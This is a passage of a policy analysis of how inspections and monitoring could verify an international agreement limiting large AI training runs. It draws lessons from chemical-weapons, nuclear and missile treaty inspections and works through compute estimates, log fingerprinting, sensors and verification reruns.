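The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. Governments still seem to prefer milder procedures. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States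 Parties*). At the same conference Russia accused Ukraine of violations and pointed to its own 2025 request for OPCW assistance, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) reports that the United States still maintains its accusation. The report was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. In June 2025 Israel bombed a research complex that it said was part of Iran's chemical weapons programme. Israel could not have requested an inspection because it has not ratified the convention, but the United States could have.

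The experts at Tucker's workshop discussed why governments hold back from requesting inspections. The convention sets no standard of evidence, so a request is a political decision. Any supporting information a government gives the Council will probably leak, which could expose its spies. The accused state may demand an inspection in return. Many governments would see a request without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face", but such talks would warn a guilty state. Each year without a request has also made the first one look more dramatic.

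An inspection that finds nothing could embarrass the government that asked for it. In the workshop's fictional scenario, the inspectors leave after 84 hours with unanswered questions but no proof. The inspected government then calls the request abusive and demands compensation for its expenses, lost profits and bad publicity. The real convention allows the Council to consider charging some of the cost to a state that abuses its right to request an inspection.

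Britain avoided these risks after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. It accused Russia but used none of the convention's formal procedures for clarification or challenge inspection, according to UNIDIR (2021), the UN's disarmament research institute. Instead, it asked the OPCW to confirm which agent the attackers had used. That was probably sensible, because Britain would have had to name a site in Russia to request an inspection, and a small quantity of nerve agent could have come from many places.

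When states failed to file declarations or pass the necessary laws, the OPCW avoided calling this non-compliance because it did not want to create political animosity (UNIDIR (2023)). That approach helped many governments catch up on these obligations, but it is much less suitable for a government that is hiding a weapons programme.

A simpler explanation, from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that nobody requests an inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. The protector couldn't block the inspection with its own vote, since it would need 30 others, so it would have to threaten the requesting state's trade, aid or security. This may well explain why small states are cautious, but it explains less about the United States and Iran.

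The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, although nobody could observe that effect. But a government considering a violation can see that its rivals have not used this right in almost three decades.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General told its Executive Council that the Secretariat cannot start any investigation on its own (OPCW (2025)), so its staff can't step in when governments hesitate.

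For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour continuous monitoring and propose that unusual readings automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state would have to accuse another. They leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, which is most of the difficulty.

Suppose a monitoring body checks 1,000 sites once a day, or 365,000 times a year. If one check in 1,000 produces a false alarm, the body would order 365 needless inspections a year. To keep the number down to 20, it would have to limit false alarms to one in about 18,000 checks. This would be hard because a heatwave, a new customer or a faulty meter can change a site's power readings.

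It would be more practical for an alarm to trigger a demand for an explanation, with supporting records, within a few hours. An inspection would follow automatically unless technical staff accepted the explanation. If good explanations settled 19 out of 20 false alarms, the 365 alarms would lead to about 18 inspections.

Governments would still argue about the automatic triggers, but they would do so before anyone was under suspicion. The bigger weakness is that undeclared sites send no data of their own. Power and export records might reveal a large site, but states would still need the right to request inspections of small ones. The MIRI draft allows inspections based on the technical body's own analysis, which is a partial step towards automatic triggers, but both governments must still agree to each inspection.

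Regular use might also make inspections less insulting. The experts at Tucker's workshop thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the convention. A compute agreement could require every major party to receive a few short-notice inspections a year at random times, so that being inspected would not be a sign of suspicion.

### From notice to entry

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed timetable for challenge inspections, whereas the MIRI draft has one main deadline.

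| Step | Chemical convention, undeclared site | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Proceeds unless the Council blocks it within 12 hours | Consensus of the council, with no deadline |
| Notice to the inspected state | At least 12 hours before the team lands | No separate notice period |
| Watching the exits | The state starts recording vehicles within 12 hours of the landing | Officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it once the council has decided |
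| Arrival at the site's boundary | Within 36 hours of the landing | No separate deadline |
| Negotiation over the boundary | Up to 72 hours more | None |
| Entry | Within 108 hours of the landing | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |

With the minimum notice of 12 hours, the inspected state can therefore keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for 120 hours, or five days, after it learns of the inspection. The time limits are shorter for chemical plants that the state has already declared. The state must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours of landing and may spend no more than three hours on the briefing, which makes 39 hours including the 12 hours' notice.

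Tucker's fictional scenario shows how a government can delay an inspection without breaking a rule. The United States requests an inspection at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The OPCW has no aircraft, and the commercial flights are nearly full, so four inspectors land on Tuesday afternoon and the other 26 on Wednesday. The host keeps the first four near the airport until everyone has arrived and its officials have examined six tonnes of equipment. After a five-hour drive, the team reaches the site at 2 a.m. on Thursday. The two sides have already agreed on the boundary, but the host waits the full 108 hours and opens the site at 5 a.m. on Sunday, more than 141 hours after the request.

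Governments could prevent some of this delay by making travel arrangements in advance, as the convention requires, but many have not. According to the OPCW, by 31 May 2025 only 144 of the 193 member states had issued or promised its inspectors two-year multiple-entry visas or did not require them to have visas. Fifty-one had not named an airport or other point of entry, and about half had not given the OPCW standing or fast-track clearance for special flights. A compute agreement should settle these matters before a country's first monitored training run, while its government still wants something from the inspectorate.

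The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline would be much quicker, but it is for the state to open the site, not for inspectors to reach it. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. A direct flight between Washington and Beijing takes about 14 hours, so a team from the other capital could arrive after the 24 hours even if it left at once. Inspectors would have to live in the country already, as they did at Votkinsk and in Utah.

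A government may also lose time by asking questions before it requests an inspection. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it. The convention allows ten days for an answer, which Scher and colleagues shortened because digital developments spread fast. Even so, asking first would give the accused state nearly a week's warning.

With the cap of 20 inspections a year, inspectors can't search a large country by trial and error. If one of 200 suspicious buildings contained a hidden cluster and the inspectors chose at random, they would have a 10 percent chance of finding it in a year. Inspections can confirm a good tip from intelligence or a whistleblower, but they are unlikely to find a hidden cluster without one.

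### How travel became the dispute under New START

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to restart them, Russia temporarily withdrew its sites from inspection. Its foreign ministry complained that Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine, and that Russian inspectors and aircrews had trouble getting visas for the countries they needed to cross. It argued that American inspectors had no such problems, so a restart would have favoured the United States.

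The State Department replied that its sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspectors from travelling to the United States and doing their work.

Russia's complaint had merit, since a right to inspect is of little use to a team that can't reach the site. But the two governments could have negotiated a route, perhaps at the November 2022 meeting of the treaty's joint commission, which Russia postponed. In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in violation for refusing inspections. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February, he cited Western support for Ukraine, including support for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases, rather than flights. The travel complaint was probably genuine but not Russia's main reason for refusing inspections.

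In June 2023 the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews as a countermeasure. The New START treaty expired in February 2026 without another inspection.

The United States and China could easily have the same dispute, since they already restrict each other's technology and could restrict visas or flights in a crisis. The MIRI draft lists visa bans among the measures that governments should try before protective actions. Its articles on inspections should exempt inspectors from these bans, but they do not. An agreement should also name at least two flight routes and require the host to provide transport if all of them close. Inspectors already living in the country would be less exposed to such disputes, although the host could still expel them.

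### What a day of delay costs

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, performs

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

at 40 percent utilisation. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's prohibited level, in about seven hours.

| Time from notice or decision to entry | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents |
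|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (MIRI draft) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 39 hours (chemical convention, declared plant) | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 120 hours (chemical convention, undeclared site) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

At the large site, even the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline would leave enough time for more than three prohibited runs, and halving it would still leave enough for at least one. At the small site, a prohibited run would take 29 days, so it matters much less whether inspectors arrive after one day or five. Large sites are the easiest to find, so they are the most likely to be under continuous monitoring already.

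Inspectors at a large site will therefore usually arrive too late to stop a training run. Their job will be to find out what happened, and their success will depend on how much evidence has survived.

A short delay does little to undermine an inspection of hardware, which is hard to remove unnoticed. If the 100,000 chips are in eight-chip servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each, the servers alone weigh about 1,600 tonnes. Removing them would take many lorries, which satellites and observers at the gates could see. Digital records are more vulnerable, because somebody with the right access can change or delete them in minutes. The 12 hours' notice given under the Chemical Weapons Convention would therefore be acceptable for a chip count, but it would leave far too much time to tamper with unprotected logs.

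Long delays also cast doubt on physical evidence. In April 2018, more than a week after the attack on Douma in Syria, OPCW inspectors were still waiting to enter the town. A diplomatic source feared that evidence had been removed, and the American envoy suspected Russian tampering, according to TRT World's *US says Russia 'may have tampered' with attack site in Syria*. Russia had promised not to interfere and blamed the delay on American air strikes. The delay gave each side a reason to doubt what the inspectors would find, whether or not anyone had tampered with the site.

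### Keeping evidence until inspectors arrive

For these reasons, continuous monitoring and protected records matter more than getting inspectors to a site quickly. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom governments sent to each other. The IAEA has cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation has a worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities.

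A data centre could keep its logs on site and still let inspectors detect later changes to them. At regular intervals, its computers would calculate a short digital fingerprint of the latest log and send it to the inspectorate. The fingerprint wouldn't disclose the log's contents, but any change to the log would produce a different one. When inspectors arrived, they would calculate each log's fingerprint again and compare it with the one sent earlier. If a log was missing, the inspectorate would still have its fingerprint, and the operator would have to explain the log's absence.

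The interval between fingerprints would determine how much work remained unprotected. With daily fingerprints, the large site could perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations before the next one was due. Hourly fingerprints would reduce that to 1.4 × 10²³, about a seventh of the prohibited level.

A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the log since the computer sent the fingerprint. The log could have been false from the start, so inspectors would need to compare it with independent measurements, such as power readings. An operator could also stop sending fingerprints, but the inspectorate would notice within an hour and could ask why while the chips were still running.

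The agreement would also have to specify how long operators must keep the logs themselves, since a fingerprint is useless without the file it came from. A 90-day limit could run out before inspectors get in, even if inspections are supposed to start within 24 hours. Syria kept one expert out for more than two years by refusing a visa. Operators should therefore have to keep any disputed log until the inspectorate agrees that they can delete it.

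## What inspectors may see, and with whose instruments

A preserved log is of little use if the operator can refuse to let inspectors read it. Arms-control agreements deal with this through managed access, rules that let an inspected party protect its secrets while giving inspectors enough evidence to settle the question. The rules have to cover equipment as well as people, because a scanner may record more than its owner is entitled to know.

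### Covered equipment and rooms chosen at random

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention starts with the requesting state drawing a perimeter on a map around the suspected place, at least 10 metres outside any building. The inspected state may propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole requested area and should normally stay close to the requested line. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final, but that state must still give access within the requested perimeter.

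In the meantime, inspectors may take air and soil samples in a strip outside the perimeter and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars as they leave. That exemption does little harm at a weapons plant, where the evidence is bulky, but somebody could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a pocket-sized drive. A compute agreement would have to allow searches of departing staff or accept that some data will leave.

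Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate access place by place. The host must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitution's rules on property and searches, and it may protect national security. It can take papers off desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that inspectors learn nothing about the factory's other products. A similar test for AI would show only whether a training run had passed the compute limit.

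The host may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms instead of entering all of them. Suppose a data centre has ten halls and inspectors may choose three. If an undeclared training run used one hall, they would have a 30 percent chance of choosing it. If it used five, they would have a 92 percent chance of choosing at least one. Random selection therefore works best against large violations. But an operator can stop a job or move it to another hall within minutes, so inspectors would need to see the chosen halls' past records as well as the halls themselves.

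A host that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. A glance from the door may show that a room contains no chemical reactor, but an inspector at the door of a data hall would see the same racks whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Covering computers and logging them off, which the convention lists as protective measures, would also hide the evidence that a compute inspector came for.

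The IAEA's Additional Protocol has a stricter rule. Article 7 of the model text lets a state request managed access for safety and security reasons, to protect commercial secrets, or to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what it needs to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The protocol grew out of the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, of a large covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that the agency had almost entirely missed on its annual visits to declared sites (Kerr and Nikitin 2017).

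The chemical convention requires the host to make an effort, whereas the protocol requires that inspectors be able to give credible assurance. An operator that has honestly lost the only log that could explain a month of computing may meet the convention's standard by offering everything it has left, but inspectors still can't give that assurance. The protocol's standard suits data centres better because their records are easy to lose, on purpose or by accident.

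Article 7 also lets a state name in advance the places where it may want managed access. A compute agreement could make this compulsory. Operators would then have to identify their sensitive halls before any suspicion arose, which would make it harder to invent a reason for secrecy on the day of an inspection.

### Diplomats at Iraq's presidential sites

Managed access is about what inspectors see once they are inside. In the winter of 1997–98, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM into eight presidential sites at all, arguing that inspections there would violate its sovereignty and dignity. The sites were large compounds with offices and storage buildings as well as palaces, and UNSCOM suspected that Iraq might hide documents or materials there. The United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq.

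On 23 February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Tariq Aziz signed a memorandum of understanding in Baghdad. Iraq promised UNSCOM and the IAEA immediate and unrestricted access throughout the country, but a Special Group would visit the eight presidential sites under additional procedures written for those sites. The group consisted of UNSCOM and IAEA experts, together with senior diplomats whom Annan appointed. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who ran the UN's disarmament department, led the group.

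Charles Duelfer, the American deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the experts on the first visits in late March and early April. He reported that Iraq had clearly emptied the sites beforehand and that the team had found no documents or computers outside Baghdad.

Iraq gave up its claim that the sites were off limits. In return, the UN gave up surprise visits to them, which left Iraq weeks to prepare, and accepted that some places deserved special treatment because of who owned them. The visits established that the buildings existed and that inspectors could enter them, but could not establish what had been there in January.

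The diplomats were useful mainly as witnesses. If Iraq accused an inspector of insulting behaviour, or an inspector accused Iraq of obstruction, someone outside UNSCOM could say what had happened. But their role was not to judge technical evidence, and their presence gave more governments access to sensitive sites. A diplomat in a data centre could report that the operator had kept a door locked, but probably could not tell whether the computers behind it were running training or inference.

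The compromise probably postponed the bombing, which was worth something. But Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections that August, and American and British air strikes followed in December. When the Security Council sent inspectors back in 2002, resolution 1441 required the same access to presidential sites as to any others.

### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

At the Votkinsk missile plant, the Soviet Union had already accepted American inspectors at the gate but objected to one of their machines.

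The United States and the Soviet Union had equal rights under the 1987 missile treaty but unequal equipment. The American inspectors at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner for measuring vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The Soviet inspectors in Utah had four cameras and a long black-and-white striped pole. Both governments worried about what visitors might notice. When American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases in 1988, paper covered the dials in the launch control centres. Tarpaulins hid computer consoles at American bases (Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors*).

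The Votkinsk plant assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and had also made the SS-20, which the treaty banned. The two missiles were similar enough that the Americans feared an SS-20 could leave the plant disguised as an SS-25. They therefore built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railway wagon, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. A history of the American inspection agency on the Federation of American Scientists website describes its installation in January 1990, after the two governments had signed an agreement on its use.

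The Americans soon declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed, raising concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Soviet officials wanted to be sure the machine would not photograph more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about the effect of X-rays on the missile's solid fuel.

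On 1 March a missile left the factory in a railway wagon. The Americans measured it by hand and asked for a scan, but the Soviet officials refused. The two sides agreed to move the wagon into a building inside the American compound, where both watched it while their governments talked.

On 9 March, while the talks were still going on, Soviet officials announced that the wagon would leave. The American commander declared that the Soviet Union had denied his government its rights. He ordered photographs and asked the Soviet side to open the missile's canister, and they agreed. Inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25, since the SS-20 had two. Two more missiles left later that day after only a manual inspection.

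US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, the changes did not reduce what the machine could do under the earlier agreement. The machine was scanning missiles by the end of March.

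The Americans gave up X-ray evidence on three missiles. They had looked inside one, which arguably gave them better evidence, but had only outside measurements of the other two. The Soviet Union stopped trying to keep the scanner idle and accepted its use, though its images might show more than a tape measure could. Lifflander writes that Washington called the affair an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which probably made it easier for both governments to settle.

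This was a better compromise than the one in Iraq. It addressed the actual objection, which was to how the machine operated, and exempted no category of missiles from scanning. As a fallback, the Americans could open any eight canisters a year at random until CargoScan was working. Soviet officials seem to have preferred a few inspectors with torches to a machine that kept recordings, so engineers who assume that governments will find sensors less threatening than inspectors may be wrong.

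Someone also has to pay for delays. The factory told the Americans that its fines for late delivery had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would contribute. A delay would cost a data centre much more. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If they last four years, leaving them idle for nine days wastes about $1.9 million of that.

### A ladder of access for a data centre

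The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and to use more intrusive ones only if necessary. The ladder below applies that rule to a data centre, using methods from Baker and colleagues and the MIRI draft.

| Rung | What it can prove | What it exposes | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power readings | Whether the site was busy | How much work the operator has | Mainly armed forces with secret sites |
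| Chip count | How much computing was possible | The size and layout of the cluster | Operators and security services |
| Network and power sensors | Roughly how hard the chips worked, and whether they exchanged data as in training | The timing and structure of jobs, perhaps the data itself | Operators, chip makers and cloud customers |
| Job logs | Which jobs the operator recorded | Customers' names and research schedules | Developers and cloud customers |
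| Code and data read on site | What the declared job was and how many operations it needed | Training methods, personal or classified data | Developers, privacy regulators and security services |
| Reruns of declared training | Whether the declared job produces the declared model | Code, data and weights, if the computers used are not secure | Developers and their governments |

To see why inspectors might need the higher rungs, take a site with 10,000 H100s, each capable of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second (990 TFLOP/s). At 40 percent utilisation, in 30 days it performs

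10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The operator has declared one training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft would ban a run of that size, so this example assumes a looser agreement that allows it but requires developers to declare all large runs. About 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained, enough for a second run slightly larger than the declared one.

The operator may have carried out a secret training run, or the chips may have spent half the month idle or serving customers. The declared run may also have been inefficient, since at 19.5 percent utilisation it would have kept all 10,000 chips busy for the full 30 days.

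Power readings taken outside the site could quickly test whether idle chips explain the gap. If the site drew close to full power all month, most of the chips were probably working. If it drew very little for two weeks, idle chips would be a good explanation, and inspectors would have little reason to read anyone's code.

A **chip count** can't distinguish the four cases, because the site would have the same 10,000 chips in each. Utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, according to Baker and colleagues. The site could therefore have performed anything from less than 2.6 × 10²³ to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the month. Inspectors still need the count, because without it they wouldn't know whether the site had 10,000 chips or 15,000.

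### What sensors can and cannot settle

Network sensors may help distinguish training a model from running one for customers. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. Heavy traffic between halls in the second half of the month would therefore be suspicious, but it would not prove a violation, because some scientific simulations also need fast connections.

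A verifier can use power sensors inside the site for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, which compares the work the chips could have done with the work the operator has declared. The simplest version counts chip-hours. Our site had 10,000 chips for 720 hours, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, one chip performs about 1.43 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the declared run accounts for 3.5 million chip-hours and leaves 3.7 million unaccounted for.

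The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If an honest operator's software reached only 30 percent, the declared run would have taken 4.7 million chip-hours, and inspectors who assumed 40 percent would wrongly treat 1.2 million of them as suspicious. If inspectors assumed 30 percent to be lenient, an operator who secretly reached 40 percent could hide 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over the MIRI draft's prohibited level.

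Baker and colleagues suggest helping slower operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. This would reduce false alarms but could involve teaching a competitor to train models more efficiently. They consider the transfer limited because many developers already reach about 50 percent efficiency in training. A government that restricts chip exports to that competitor may be more concerned.

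Measuring operations directly from power use is hard too. The electricity a chip needs for each operation depends on the type of calculation, the movement of data, the clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Some software also repeats calculations to avoid storing their results. If the declared run repeated a third of its operations, the chips performed 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations for it, and the unexplained part falls from 5.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁴. An agreement has to specify whether repeated operations count.

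Even if sensors were equally accurate everywhere, they would leave more room for cheating at the largest sites. In our example, a 5 percent error hides about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. At a site with ten times as many chips, the same percentage error hides 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a complete run of the size the operator declared.

### Reading the records and repeating the work

A job log could show that customers used the remaining chip-hours, but the operator's own computers produced it, so inspectors would compare it with the sensor readings. If the log recorded two weeks of serving customers while the network carried traffic typical of training, inspectors could ask the operator about that specific discrepancy.

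Inspectors could also interview staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such interviews only with the host's representatives present, and the host may object to questions it considers irrelevant (*General Rules of Verification*). These rules protect secrets, but an employee is unlikely to reveal a hidden training run in front of the employer.

Baker and colleagues describe a cheap way for employees to check a developer's records without showing them to inspectors. The developer puts its declarations, such as training code and the allocation of compute to projects, on one laptop. An employee reads the parts that concern their own work, while representatives of both sides sit where they can see the employee but not the screen. The inspectors may take away only a digital fingerprint of the declarations, to check that the developer makes the same claims elsewhere. The employee can later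 tell the inspectors in private whether the declarations were true. This won't work if everyone who knows the truth is loyal to the employer.

Inspectors who read the code and data on site would learn how many operations the declared job should have taken. The MIRI draft requires supervision, a record of who looked at what, and protection against copying. Scher and colleagues say training data may include health records, banking data and classified material, so even a developer willing to show its methods may be unable to show all of its data.

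The draft also lets the technical body, an international office, request copies of the model saved during training, including the finished one. The office can therefore ask for the model's weights, even though a separate rule bars inspectors from carrying data out of the facility. It would be safer to let the office test the model inside the facility.

**Reruns** test whether the declared training happened. A developer normally saves its model at intervals during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring saved versions at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result roughly matches. Suppose the run has 1,000 of these segments and the operator has falsified 100 of them. Ten random reruns would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one falsified segment, and 30 would raise that to 96 percent.

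Ten reruns would take 5 × 10²² operations, or about 15 days on a secure cluster of 100 H100s. Thirty would take about 44 days. More reruns would give a more reliable answer, but inspectors would have to wait longer or use a larger cluster.

Matching results don't rule out fraud. A dishonest operator might splice together records from different runs, or write "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring developers to start from verifiably random weights and use the training data in a verifiably random order. Models increasingly generate their own data during training, however, and the order of that data can't be fixed in advance, so those runs would need other checks.

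In our example, even a perfect rerun would confirm only the declared 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To confirm that the rest of the compute was used to serve customers, inspectors would have to rerun a sample of the customers' requests. Even if the operator were innocent and willing to help, this evidence would contain the private questions of people who never agreed to an inspection.

Inspectors should establish the total amount of computing before they ask for code. They could use power readings, a chip count and network sensors to work out how large the gap is between declared and actual computing, and when it arose. They could then limit their requests for logs and reruns to that period.

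### Who builds the instruments

Governments have long let inspectors leave monitoring devices behind. According to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote, the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. SIPRI notes that instruments became more important to US-Russian work on nuclear transparency in the late 1990s, when the two countries proved unwilling to exchange classified technical information. The countries could use instruments to answer a question without handing over the underlying data.

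Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW keeps custody of inspectors' equipment and must calibrate it and protect it against tampering. The host may examine each item on arrival and exclude anything that doesn't match the approved description. These rules suit portable instruments that leave with the team. Sensors in a data centre might stay for years next to the most valuable information in the building, so both sides need to check them more thoroughly.

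A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers. One connection between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the tap would keep only a random sample. A tap inside the server, on the connections between chips, would capture more, but engineers would have to modify proprietary parts that carry about ten times as much data. Baker and colleagues also consider the analysis unsolved, because nobody yet has a complete method for proving from these samples that the cluster ran only the declared code.

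Power and temperature sensors are simpler to build, and the data they collect is much less sensitive. A verifier might need one for every chip to keep errors small, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

For both kinds of device, Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that all parties use. The host could watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The verifier would use suppliers it trusts and enclosures that reveal tampering. The host would also limit what the devices could send out, possibly by keeping them off the internet.

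Limiting a device's output protects some secrets much better than others. A device allowed to send out one 32-byte fingerprint an hour could send about 280 kilobytes in a year. At that rate, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than three million years to leak. But 280 kilobytes is roughly a hundred pages of text, enough to describe a valuable training method. The host should therefore recalculate the fingerprints before they leave, to check that nobody has replaced them with other data.

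The reruns need a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and secure the chips in a small cluster while the host controls the space around it, so that neither side has to trust the other's guards with both jobs. The host would supervise the operators, search them for storage devices as they leave and block radio signals, if necessary with a metal enclosure around the room.

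Even then, the verifier might want the same type of chip as the developer, because different chips can give slightly different results. If the developer's country made the chips, they might contain a hidden function that helps false records pass the test. The verifier could require a version of the code that runs on its own chips. Imitating the original chip in software would also avoid the problem, but an engineer interviewed for the paper put the overhead at around 10,000 times.

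### When a government distrusts the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip connects to. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

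Such a device could replace much inspection work, but a government would have to accept a foreign-designed processor that can access its chips' memory and interfere with the chips. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation among its possible verification methods, which would let the Executive Council disable chips when it could not confirm compliance. A country without a seat on that council would see this more as a way for others to shut down its chips than as a measuring instrument.

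China has already objected to a much weaker possibility. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had been proposing that exported AI chips be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or would let anyone control them remotely.

The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor, and it may also have wanted to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. An outsider can't easily separate that motive from a concern about security, just as it was hard to separate Iraq's complaints about American inspectors from its wish to avoid inspections. Still, the dispute shows that a government may treat a device as it would an inspector, asking who made it and whose interests it serves.

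There are good technical reasons for suspicion. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security features of this kind from Intel and AMD. Some hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A dispute over a device could also do more damage than an objection to a person, because rejecting a sensor design could leave the inspectorate unable to monitor any site that uses it. An agreement should therefore approve at least two designs from different makers and specify what happens while the parties argue. At Votkinsk, the fallback was to open a few canisters. At a data centre, resident inspectors could take over, and if they couldn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

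Starting with simple power sensors and physical checks of network cables would be sensible. These would give less evidence than FlexHEGs, but both sides could take the sensors apart and understand what they do. An agreement could add more capable devices after each side's engineers had tried to break them.

### Military data centres

Armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no foreign monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. Article VII(5) of the MIRI draft therefore lets the technical body treat sites differently depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

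Scher and colleagues include this rule to make the agreement more acceptable, but they recognise that it could seem unfair. This objection is strong. A commercial operator in India might have to show its training code to American and Chinese inspectors, while the operators of an American or Chinese military site with the same chips had to allow only a few sensors. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and they would also benefit most from the exception because they have the most military computing.

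Remote monitoring is still immature, so the rule would also weaken verification by replacing inspectors with automated devices at military sites, where governments have the best means and excuses for hiding something. A government might even move a prohibited project to a military base because access would be more limited there.

Inspections can be fair without using the same methods at every site. A military site could keep foreigners away from its code if it gave equally good evidence in another way. The draft already requires chips to be switched off wherever the technical body finds the evidence insufficient. A revised Article VII(5) should make clear that this rule also covers sensitive sites, because otherwise those that allow less access could easily end up giving weaker evidence.

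Even an exemption for about 80 H100s could allow a prohibited training run, since at 40 percent utilisation those chips could reach the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Most armed forces would want more than 80 chips, and a larger unmonitored site could reach that level sooner.

Limiting the connections between chips is a more promising method, and the draft allows it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections outside it. The chips could still run language models for their users, but the groups could not efficiently combine for one large training run. A single group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

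Inspectors could check and seal the cables without reading any code or seeing what the military used the models for. They would still need physical access, plus cameras or repeated visits to make sure nobody added faster connections later. Better methods for training across slow connections could also weaken the limit. Armed forces that wanted to train large models would object, but the agreement in the MIRI draft is supposed to prevent those runs.

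## Audits of a company under its own government's law

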